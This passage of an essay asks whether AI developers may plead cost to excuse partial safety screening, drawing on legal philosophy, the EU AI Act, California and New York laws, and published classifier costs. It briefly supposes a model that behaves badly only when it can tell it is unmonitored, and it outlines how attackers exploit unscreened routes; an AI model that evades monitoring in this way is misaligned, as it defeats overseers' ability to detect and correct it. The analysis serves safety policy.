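The feasibility standard also does not require precautions that would close down an industry. The US Supreme Court quoted a 1974 judgment in which a federal appeals court said that Congress did not seem to have meant "to protect employees by putting their employers out of business". The law professor Dov Waisman describes the limit as the point where further precautions would threaten the existence or competitive stability of the regulated industries. But the appeals court accepted that a standard could be feasible even if it ruined a single employer that had lagged behind the rest of its industry.

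Suppose a legislature applied this standard to the invented developer, whose full screening prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. The developer would have to screen every request whether that cost $20 million, $100 million or even $300 million, as long as AI companies in general could pay that much and survive. British inspectors would probably consider $300 million grossly disproportionate. But if spending $10 million each would bankrupt the whole industry, the standard would not require full screening at that price, although spending $10 million to prevent $50 million of harm is clearly worthwhile.

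The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object to the standard on these grounds. In their abstract, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Against Feasibility Analysis*, they say it leads to both too much regulation and too little, and lacks a moral justification.

*Donovan* therefore supports the fourth view only in part. A developer could not escape a feasibility standard by showing that a safeguard costs more than it is worth, or that it cannot afford a safeguard its competitors can. But an entire industry could escape the standard by showing that it would not survive compliance, whereas the fourth view holds that an industry that cannot operate safely should not operate. The case was also about how strict a rule a regulator may write, not how a court should treat a company that has broken one.

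### Why safety might come before savings

The legal philosopher Gregory Keating (2019), in *Between absolutism and efficiency*, tries to supply the justification that Masur and Posner could not find. He argues that American law already contains standards that neither forbid endangering life altogether, which would rule out driving, nor require whichever option has the greatest benefits net of costs. He thinks people who write about risk wrongly assume that these two approaches are the only ones.

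The safe-level standard is the strictest, and it forbids anyone to create a significant risk of serious injury. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* gives the example of a 1996 statute on pesticide residue in food, which requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", even to unusually vulnerable people. Regulators do not have to consider the cost under the statute. The feasibility standard allows more risk, and the cost-benefit test usually allows the most.

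Keating would use the cost-benefit test only for losses that money can repair. If the danger is death or serious injury, the activity should meet the safe-level standard. It may meet the lower feasibility standard instead only if nobody can make it safe and it is too important to give up. His examples include milling cotton, refining petroleum and, roughly, driving.

He bases this on the importance of being able to run one's own life. Death, disability and disease damage that ability whatever a person's goals, while most benefits help only people who want them. For example, you may break a man's arm to save him from drowning, but not, without his consent, to inject him with a serum that would make him as clever as David Hume, even though that might benefit him greatly.

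Keating, in *Negligent Wrongs*, also borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A piece of transmitting equipment falls on a television technician during a live match watched by tens of millions of people. He is in agony, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for half an hour. If each viewer would pay a little to keep watching, the total could exceed any value we put on the technician's suffering. Keating thinks his colleagues must free him anyway, because no viewer would lose anything close to what he is suffering. In Keating's view, we should sacrifice safety only for an interest of similar urgency.

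This reasoning would count against most AI developers' appeals to cost. A developer might save $6 million a year by not screening 30% of requests and pass all of it on to ten million customers, who would gain 60 cents each. No customer's claim to 60 cents compares with a stranger's claim not to die in an attack. Vaccine researchers and hospital patients have a much stronger claim than these customers, because their own lives or other people's may depend on the model.

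Keating also responds to a developer that says it could save more lives by spending the $6 million on medical research. He says it would be "beyond bizarre" for a manufacturer to respond to an injured customer's claim by promising a donation to the American Cancer Society. The manufacturer has a particular responsibility to the people its product endangers, and it cannot meet that responsibility by helping someone else. The developer likewise has a particular responsibility for what its own model helps people do.

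It is less clear which of Keating's standards would apply to AI, because that depends on how broadly we describe the activity. "Using AI" may already be as hard to give up as refining petroleum, so the feasibility standard would apply, whereas "releasing this model to the public in June" is easy to give up and would fall under the safe-level standard. A developer will prefer the broader description, but the narrower one seems more accurate when the company could withhold one model, or one ability of that model, without depriving anyone of AI in general.

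Keating's critics also have a point about consistency. The legal scholar Dan Priel thinks that people give safety special weight partly because they react differently to familiar and unusual dangers, or to known and unknown victims, and that these reactions are poor moral guides. Keating agrees that people judge small chances of terrible harm badly, but replies that this does not make the priority of safety a mistake, since there are good reasons for it. His reply is convincing for the technician, whose suffering is certain. When each of many people faces only a minute risk, it is harder to say when their claims outweigh other people's convenience, and Keating relies on the word "significant" in his standards to settle it.

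### The All or Nothing Problem

Under the fourth view, a developer is at fault if it builds the model and screens 70% of requests, but blameless if it never builds the model and so does nothing for anyone. This may seem strange, since the developer at fault has done most of what is right.

The philosopher Joe Horton described a similar puzzle in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to crush two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child, or save both, and her arms will be crushed whether she saves one or both. Most people think she may do nothing, because losing both arms is too great a sacrifice to be morally required. Most people also think it would be wrong to save only one child, since she could save the other without any further injury. But together these judgments seem to imply that, if she isn't going to save both children, she ought to let both die, which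 is very hard to believe.

Horton's solution is that the rescuer may walk away if she is unwilling to lose her arms. But if she is willing to lose them to save one child, she cannot cite that loss as a reason for not saving the other, so she ought to save both.

Some failures by developers closely resemble saving one child. Suppose a company has bought a classifier that detects requests about chemical and biological weapons, and runs it on every request, but acts only on the chemical warnings. Acting on the biological warnings too would cost almost nothing. The company cannot cite the classifier's price as an excuse, because it has already paid it.

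Partial screening differs from Horton's case because screening the last 30% of requests would cost another $6 million. Horton's passer-by might also be allowed to save only one child if saving the second meant losing her legs as well. His argument therefore does not show that a developer that pays for some screening must pay for all of it.

The claim about building is easier to defend on other grounds. In the rescue, doing nothing leaves two children to die, which is why it is so hard to believe that the passer-by ought to do nothing rather than save one. Nobody dies because a developer never builds its model, whereas building it with half the safeguards exposes strangers to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. It is therefore not paradoxical to prefer no model to a half-protected one.

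The comparison with rescue is closer when the model saves lives. If a hospital service would save 100 patients a year, withholding it means leaving those patients to die, and withholding it is no longer obviously better than running it with partial screening. To justify running it, the developer would have to show that the patients depend on it and that it could not serve them without also accepting everyone else's unscreened requests. The developer will often be unable to show the second, because it can offer a separate service to hospitals.

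A developer that will ignore the advice to hold back and launch anyway should usually screen 70% of requests rather than none. A regulator that punished partial screening as severely as no screening would give such a developer no reason to screen any requests.

### What 70% screening buys

Screening only 70% of requests can provide much less than 70% of the protection, because attackers can look for the gap. Even if protection is proportional to the share of requests screened, the hypothetical developer spends $14 million a year to prevent $35 million of expected harm, then saves $6 million by skipping the other 30%, which would have prevented another $15 million.

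Suppose that half of the attackers find the unscreened route, perhaps because the developer does not screen requests in one language or from one older version of its app. Screening does not stop them, but it still gives proportional protection against the other half. It therefore prevents only $17.5 million of harm, and the developer forgoes $32.5 million of harm prevention to save the same $6 million. If every attacker finds the route, the developer forgoes the full $50 million, and the $14 million it spends on screening prevents no harm.

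| Attackers who find the unscreened route | Harm prevented by 70% screening | Benefit forgone by skipping 30% | Harm prevented minus the $14 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $35 million | $15 million | $21 million |
| Half | $17.5 million | $32.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 60% | $14 million | $36 million | Nothing |
| All | Nothing | $50 million | A loss of $14 million |

If more than 60% of attackers find the gap, partial screening costs more than the harm it prevents. On these figures, the developer would then do better to screen nothing, and far better to screen everything. In the worst case, spending the last $6 million takes the developer from no protection to full protection, so cost is a very weak excuse for not spending it.

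Choosing the unscreened requests at random does not necessarily solve the problem. If a developer screens a random 70% of requests, an attacker who sends the same request five times has an 83% chance that at least one copy will go unscreened, and after ten tries the chance is 97%. Random screening works much better if the developer closes an attacker's account the first time it catches him and he cannot easily open another. If he needs answers to ten separate requests, the chance that all ten go unscreened is then about six in a million, so screening 70% of requests would stop nearly every such attack that full screening would stop.

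Safeguards protect roughly in proportion to how much they cover when the danger comes from accidents, or from harm to the same people the safeguard covers. If a model sometimes gives patients the wrong dose of a drug, checking 70% of its answers will catch about 70% of the mistakes, as long as the mistakes are spread evenly. Similarly, giving more users a feature that directs them to help when they are suicidal protects more people. A developer that can't yet afford to cover everyone has a reasonable case for starting with some, because those users are protected even if others are not.

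Protecting a model from theft is at the other extreme. A thief needs only one copy, so securing seven of the ten servers that hold the model achieves very little if the thief can reach the other three. Monitoring the model itself falls in between. A model that makes careless errors will make them whether or not a run is monitored, but a model that was trying to avoid detection, and could tell when it was unmonitored, might misbehave only then.

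The fourth view is therefore most persuasive for safeguards against theft and deliberate misuse, where a small gap can undo most of the protection. The first or second view may be more sensible for safeguards against accidents, since a developer that covers 70% of the risk still provides 70% of the benefit.

### What holding back would cost

When a developer holds back, its users lose whatever the model would have done for them. Some may lose only a convenient way to write emails, but others may lose a diagnosis or a treatment. Simons thinks ordinary morality does not include an absolute rule that applies regardless of the disadvantages of precautions, and he prefers to weigh many values together. A developer may also argue that a less careful rival would build the model instead, but that is a separate dispute.

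The developer could, however, hold back by serving fewer requests rather than closing the service. The hypothetical developer spends $200 million a year on answering requests and $14 million on screening 70% of them. If both costs are proportional to the number of requests, it could screen every request it answers on the same $214 million budget by turning away fewer than 3% of requests. It would lose some revenue, but it could keep serving the hospitals and turn away new customers who have no urgent need for the model. The objection about lost benefits is therefore much weaker against a duty to shrink by 3% than against a duty to shut down.

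A strict rule could hurt small firms more, because some safeguards cost nearly as much for a small service as for a large one. Suppose a good classifier costs $4 million to develop. That is 2% of the hypothetical developer's inference spending, but four times that of a start-up that spends $1 million a year on inference. The rule could leave the market to a few rich companies, which would be bad for customers and might give those companies too much power.

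This is a good reason to make safeguards cheaper, for example by sharing classifiers or paying for them with public money, but a weaker reason to let the start-up operate without them. A company's small size does not make the strangers it endangers any safer, and Lord Reid did not suggest that a poor cricket club could use a ground that was too dangerous for a rich one. A start-up can often avoid the problem by renting a model that a larger company already screens, or by building one with too little biological knowledge to be dangerous, and such models are enough for many useful products.

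The objection that no activity is free of risk is harder to answer. Lord Porter said in *Bolton* that some risk is "an ordinary incident of life", and Keating agrees that perfect security would leave nobody free to act. The fourth view therefore needs a threshold below which a risk is acceptable. Even if the invented developer screens every request, a 0.5% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster remains. If that risk is still substantial, Lord Reid's approach requires the developer to do more than close the 30% gap. It might have to remove the dangerous knowledge from its public model and offer the full version only to laboratories it has vetted, or stop offering the model altogether.

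## Whether the cost was already counted when the duty was set

Lawmakers who write a safety rule usually know that companies will have to pay for it. For that reason, they may exempt small firms, give everyone an extra year to comply, or settle for a cheaper safeguard. If a company later breaks the rule and cites the same cost as an excuse, it is asking for that cost to be counted a second time.

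The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained why a company should not normally be excused from a duty because of a cost that was already counted when the duty was set. His account fits legal duties best, but it also affects what a company can say about its own public promises.

### Raz's account of authoritative rules

Raz used the example of an arbitrator. Suppose two companies ask an arbitrator to decide which of them should pay for a damaged shipment. She hears both sides and orders one to pay. That company can't then refuse on the grounds that the payment is expensive, since it had the chance to tell her so and her decision was supposed to take the expense into account. There was also no point in asking her if each company still meant to act on its own opinion.

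Raz thought that laws claim the same kind of authority. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, divides Raz's theory into three claims. Lawmakers should base a rule on reasons that already apply to the people who must follow it, such as the danger of a bioweapon and the price of screening. The rule then replaces those people's judgement about what to do. Lawmakers have this authority only to the extent that people are more likely to act as they should by following the rule than by deciding for themselves.

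*On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* (Moreso, 2024) explains Raz's term "protected" reasons, which he used for the reasons that a rule creates. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour gives a driver a reason to stay below 30. It also gives her an "exclusionary" reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as her wish to get home sooner. Lawmakers considered that wish when they set the limit at 30 instead of 10. She may still think the limit is too low and campaign to raise it. Similarly, a developer may tell a legislature that a rule costs too much, as long as it obeys the rule in the meantime.

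### Double counting

Suppose full screening cost the hypothetical developer $35 million a year instead of $20 million, and a legislature required it because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm. After subtracting the cost of screening, the rule would leave society $15 million better off. If the developer subtracted its $35 million again from that $15 million, it would count the same cost twice and wrongly conclude that obeying does $20 million more harm than good.

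The developer could avoid this mistake by ignoring the rule and doing the whole calculation itself. If it thought screening would prevent only $30 million of harm, it would decide not to screen. It would then count the cost only once, but it would replace the legislature's judgement with its own, which on Raz's account it must not do if the legislature is the better judge.

The test for a developer that pleads cost is therefore whether the rule-maker allowed for a burden of this kind, of roughly this size, on companies like this one. If so, the developer may not use that burden to justify breaking the rule. If the burden was unforeseen, the developer may plead it, but would still have to show that it outweighs the duty. A trade embargo, for example, might raise the price of chips so far that screening costs $300 million.

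Some rules leave whoever applies them to weigh cost against safety. A British employer that must do what is "reasonably practicable" has to consider cost to work out what the rule requires, so it can't then use the same cost as a reason to do less.

A rule-maker can also consider cost and decide to give it no weight. Congress did roughly this in the cotton dust case by telling regulators to protect workers as far as was feasible, so the mill owners couldn't argue that Congress had overlooked their expenses.

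The test applies separately to each burden. A legislature may have taken the developer's spending on chips into account without foreseeing that full screening would shut down an emergency service for hospitals. The developer could then cite the harm to patients as an excuse, but not its own spending.

### Objections to the test

Some philosophers think exclusionary reasons are just very strong ordinary reasons. Noam Gur accepts the concept but thinks it unreasonable to ignore valid reasons completely. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that people deciding whether to obey a mandatory rule never need them. Most of the test survives these criticisms, because subtracting $35 million twice is an arithmetic mistake under any theory of reasons.

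Gur's objection has more force when the rule-maker has made a mistake. Raz accepted that a rule might not bind people if it is clearly mistaken, but he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the whole sum. If people may disobey a rule whenever it contains a large mistake, they have to redo the sum every time, and the rule saves them no work. A developer could therefore ignore a statute that required it to screen messages in a language its model can't read, but could not ignore one merely because its own economists had produced a different estimate of the harm.

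#### Rules made in ignorance

Legislators often know much less than developers about what safeguards cost. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, months before OpenAI reported how much compute its monitoring used. A developer could reasonably say that no legislator had foreseen such a burden.

But a legislature that doesn't know the price can still allow for the possibility that it will be high, as a dairy does when it signs a fixed-price contract. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers, so the legislature evidently expected conditions to change. An ordinary rise in the price of monitoring is therefore hard to call unforeseen, though a hundredfold rise would be different.

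Developers may also argue that they are better judges than any legislature. Raz thought a government could have authority over some people and some subjects and lack it over others. In his example, an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A developer with the world's best biosecurity team might claim to be in the same position. It probably knows more than legislators about which classifier to buy, but it is a less reliable judge of how much to spend on protecting strangers, because it keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

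None of this would help the developer much in court. Raz was asking when a law has the moral authority it claims, and a judge will apply a valid statute even if the legislature knew less than the defendant. To win a legal argument, the developer needs words in the statute that allow for cost, or at least an official with discretion over whether to punish.

#### Rules a company writes for itself

Moore notes in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz used exclusionary reasons to explain promises as well as laws. On that approach, a company that publishes a frontier safety framework has given itself a reason not to act on some of its later doubts. The objection that a cost excuse counts the same cost twice is especially strong here, because the company chose the safeguards and knew more about their cost than any legislature could.

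The difficulty, as with Anthropic's old policy, is that the company can usually revise its framework once a safeguard becomes expensive.

Still, a company that publishes a weaker framework a month before following it gives employees, customers and regulators some chance to object, whereas they have no such chance if the company quietly ignores its existing framework and explains itself a month later.

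A company may also have written its framework without knowing what it would cost to follow. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, long before it had built the models that would need the strictest protections, and it later concluded that no company could provide some of those protections alone. Under the test, Anthropic could cite this burden as an excuse because it did not know about the burden when it made the commitment. A company could not make that argument if it had promised to screen every request on a product it was already selling, at a price it had already been quoted.

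### The EU's rules for the most powerful models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and the digital omnibus amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

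In early 2025, the European Commission estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. Few companies that can spend that much on training will be unable to afford testing the result. But the Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and it does not measure what a company can afford. Smaller companies may cross it as training becomes more efficient, so the Act requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary.

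A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but only by showing that the model does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Being unable to afford compliance is not a ground for exemption.

Article 55 sets out those duties. The developer must test the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the model adequately secure against hackers. Words like "adequate" and "mitigate" leave room for a developer to argue that a very expensive measure goes further than the article requires. But the article doesn't mention cost, so the developer would have to base that argument on the level of risk.

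The Act mentions cost where it is meant to count. Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way software can recognise, which helps people detect fakes. The marking must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account "the costs of implementation". A company may therefore choose a cheaper watermark that survives cropping but not heavy editing, if a tougher one would be far more expensive. The separate requirement to mark the content at all contains no such words, so a company that marks only 70% of its videos to save money cannot use the cost provision as an excuse.

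#### The code of practice

A developer can use the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55. The European Commission says most of the companies concerned have signed the code. A developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Cost can therefore influence how a developer complies. If the code recommends an expensive security test, the developer may use a cheaper one instead, but only if it works as well.

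A company that signs the code makes a public commitment. It had the chance to read the code and estimate its cost before signing, so pleading that cost later would count it twice. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the European Union's omnibus, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that signatories obey the law.

#### Fines

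The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The Commission can impose a fine only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer that deliberately leaves out a required test to save money has acted intentionally, so the test's cost can't help it avoid a fine on that ground. Cost might affect the size of the fine. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, respect the principle of proportionality, and take account of any commitments the company made under the code. A small developer could argue that a fine large enough to bankrupt it would be disproportionate. It would have a harder time arguing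 for a smaller fine because the missing test was expensive, since nothing in the article makes a safeguard's price a reason to reduce the fine.

Article 101 is harsher on small companies than the Act's other penalties. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that for most breaches by small firms, the fine is capped at the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed amount. Where those limits are 3% and €15 million, a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000. Under Article 101, the same start-up could face €15 million, three times its turnover.

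A developer's best chance to raise the cost of compliance may come before any fine. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. In them, a developer could explain that a safeguard will take three more months and agree on protection in the meantime. If the discussions fail, the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, as the fourth view would recommend.

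### What Europe changed because of cost

The omnibus is an unusually clear example of lawmakers discovering a burden they had not foreseen. The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing and border control and some built into products such as medical devices. Companies were supposed to comply by following detailed technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards fell behind, and governments were late in appointing the authorities that would check compliance. According to the omnibus, these delays produced a burden "heavier than expected".

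Lawmakers responded by delaying the rules. The main rules for high-risk systems in sensitive fields were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the omnibus, keeping the original date would have risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

A company that misses the December 2027 deadline will not be able to use the 2026 delay in the standards as an excuse, because it got 16 extra months to account for that delay. If the standards are still missing in November 2027, it will have a better moral argument, because the omnibus requires the Commission to make sure they are ready in good time, and lawmakers therefore seem to have assumed that companies would have them. Its legal deadline would still apply unless lawmakers moved it again.

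None of these postponements covers Article 55. Stieffatre reports in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that the article's duties have applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and models already on sale when they took effect have until 2027 to comply. The developer of a new frontier model therefore can't cite the omnibus to justify delaying tests for systemic risk.

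Companies with existing products also received a short delay on marking. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer systems had to comply at once. Lawmakers gave companies these four months to adapt without disrupting the market. That period has ended, so a company still working on its watermark needs a reason other than the ordinary time and expense of adding one.

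#### Relief for small firms

The omnibus also extended help for small companies. Very small firms could already meet some of the Act's quality-management requirements for high-risk systems in a simplified way, and now all small and medium-sized firms can, unless they are linked to other companies. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), a guide from the industry association ACT, says several other concessions, including simpler technical documents, now reach firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. The Act also requires lower fees for small firms when outside bodies assess their systems.

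These concessions mostly reduce paperwork. The simplified procedures must not weaken protection, and firms that use them must still meet the Act's other requirements, including those on risk management and human oversight. A small firm that cites cost as an excuse is therefore asking either for paperwork relief it already has or for relief from the cost of safeguards, which lawmakers decided not to give.

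The omnibus did reduce a different duty, partly because of the burden on smaller firms. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

#### A new ban with no exception for cost

The omnibus also made one part of the Act stricter by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It applies even to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce such images and the developer has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against this.

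The word "reasonable" gives the developer some room to object to an extravagant safeguard. But the safeguard must also be adequate, meaning it must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If a start-up can't afford the only filter that works and installs a cheap one that fails, it doesn't have an adequate safeguard and is not allowed to offer the generator. Lawmakers have therefore adopted the fourth view for this danger.

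### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are now very similar. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the "broad compliance obligations" in New York's first version. In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

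| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute used to train the model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Yearly revenue at which the full duties apply | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
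| Share of the regulator's running costs | None | Large developers pay |

Both laws account for cost mainly through which companies they cover. The California legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", in findings that AGORA reproduces. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about the model when releasing it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only a company above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a safety framework, and the penalties in both laws apply only to those companies.

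A developer with revenue of $510 million can't fairly object that it earns barely more than an exempt developer with $490 million, because the legislature knew that some companies would fall just above any threshold it set. It also acknowledged that smaller developers might one day create catastrophic risks and that California might then need another law, so its reason for exempting them wasn't that they were harmless.

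New York's RAISE Act originally covered models whose training had cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change to a revenue test. Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its model is. A start-up that spent $150 million of investors' money on training but has little revenue would probably have faced the full duties under the old version, and now has only the lighter ones.

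#### Cost inside a company's own framework

Neither law contains a cost defence. Both let each large developer decide in its own framework how much screening it must do.

Suppose the hypothetical developer has revenue above $500 million. If it promises in its framework to screen every request, then screening only 70% breaches SB 53, and the $6 million it saves is no defence. If it promises to screen all requests except those from vetted laboratories, and those make up the other 30%, then screening 70% complies. The developer was free to consider cost when it chose between these frameworks, but once it has chosen the first, it can't use cost as an excuse for not following it.

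Both laws let the developer change its framework, though, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that finds full screening too expensive can therefore lawfully reduce its statutory duty. It might also write a cost exception into the framework, which the statutes do not clearly forbid.

This loophole is smaller than it looks, because both laws leave a developer's other legal duties in place. A developer that weakened its framework and then helped a terrorist could still face a negligence claim. The loophole matters more before anyone is hurt, when the framework may be the only thing the state can enforce.

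#### Penalties

Both states' laws base penalties on the severity of the violation and don't tell courts to consider the cost of compliance. Legislators had already cut the maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million in California, according to a State Assembly analysis, and by the same proportion in New York's amendments. Even before any reduction for the expense of safety, the maximum is small for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

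A developer's plea is more likely to succeed with the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. The office might reasonably decide not to sue a developer that reported an incident late, on day 17, because its only investigator was in hospital.

New York has an extra rule that resembles the fourth view. Under the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

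In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order doesn't repeal any state law. Until Congress or a court removes SB 53, a developer can cite the burden of complying as a reason to change the law, but not as a defence for breaking it.

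### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

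The companies imposed the accord's duties on themselves, so each could consider the cost when deciding whether to join and which dates to accept. All six are large and can presumably afford an auditor, and they agreed to the December deadline only weeks before it. A company that says in January that auditors charge too much would be citing a cost it could easily have checked before agreeing.

The company would have a better argument if it could not find an auditor. Six companies are looking for the same kind of expert in the same month, and there may not be enough experts for all of them. A company that had approached several firms and found none available before February could fairly say that it had not foreseen the shortage. It should still tell the White House and the public before the deadline passes, sign a contract for the earliest date it can get, and have its new safety team start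 work in the meantime.

The January standards are harder to judge. If the companies agreed to meet them before seeing them, they can't have known exactly what compliance would cost. But they knew the standards would cost something, so they can't object to an ordinary expense, though they could object if the standards required, for example, that every company double its security staff within a week.

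The accord is voluntary and carries no statutory fine of its own, so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government. The large developers among the six could give their promises more force by copying them into their frontier safety frameworks. California could then penalise a company that failed to hire its auditor, and the company could not use the auditor's fee as a defence.

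## How large the costs are, and whether they explain the shortfalls

Screening every request would add 10% to the hypothetical developer's inference spending. Published figures for real safeguards range from about 1% to more than 20%, and nearly all are the developers' own estimates. They are good enough to rule out some excuses based on cost. But in the best-known disputes about whether a developer met its safety duties, the developer did not cite cost as an excuse.

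### What screening costs

Anthropic has published the most detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model write examples of each, and trained smaller models on them. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, while the same model without them refused 14%.

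The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of inference. The researchers calculated this from a random sample of real queries, using an estimated price for each piece of text and assuming that engineers would run the classifiers efficiently. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers also raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant.

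An earlier prototype was very hard to defeat but much worse for users, because it refused about 44% of ordinary requests. Few customers would pay for such a model, so the refusals were probably a heavier burden than the computing bill.

A year later, Anthropic had a system that used much less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the classifier that read requests with one that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This made the system harder to fool but raised its compute use by half. They then added a first check that needs little compute, so that only suspicious conversations reached the more demanding classifier. This cut compute use to 27.8% of the original system's.

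The last step was to use a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the main model already produces internally as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one). A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. With the probe as its first check, the system needed 3.5% as much compute as the original. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the compute used for the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, one of the company's larger models.

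The cheaper system was also the most robust one the researchers tested. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Anthropic compares this with the earlier 0.38% and reports an 87% drop in refusals. But in the paper's own comparison, the older type of system has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop. The 1% figure also depends on the size of the model being protected. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a small model, which matters to a start-up.

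The hypothetical developer spends $200 million a year on inference. At 23.7% of that, full screening would cost $47.4 million, only slightly less than the $50 million of harm it is expected to prevent. A developer that estimated the harm a little lower could reasonably have refused. At 1%, full screening would cost $2 million, and screening the last 30% of requests would cost only $600,000. Cost would therefore have been a reasonable excuse in January 2025 but a very weak one a year later.

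Other developers could probably make similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's Gemini models outperformed language models used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide.

### Percentages of different things

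OpenAI reports a larger figure in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In some launches, up to 16% of total compute went to a reasoning model that compares content with the company's written safety policies. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. To save money, it uses small classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model should read.

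| Safeguard | Published burden | What it is a percentage of | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Inference cost of the guarded model | Estimated prices applied to a sample of real queries |
| Anthropic's second system, 2026 | About 1% | Compute for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic | Company estimate |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning, 2025 | Up to 16% | Total compute in some launches | Company statement |
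| OpenAI's monitoring of its own models, 2026 | Roughly 20% | Compute used by the monitored models | Company statement |

None of these four figures is the share of a whole company's compute or budget that goes to safety, so adding them together or ranking the companies by them would be a mistake. If monitored models used a tenth of a company's compute, for example, monitoring that took 20% as much compute as the models would use only 2% of the company's total. A developer that says safety takes 20% of its compute should say which compute it means.

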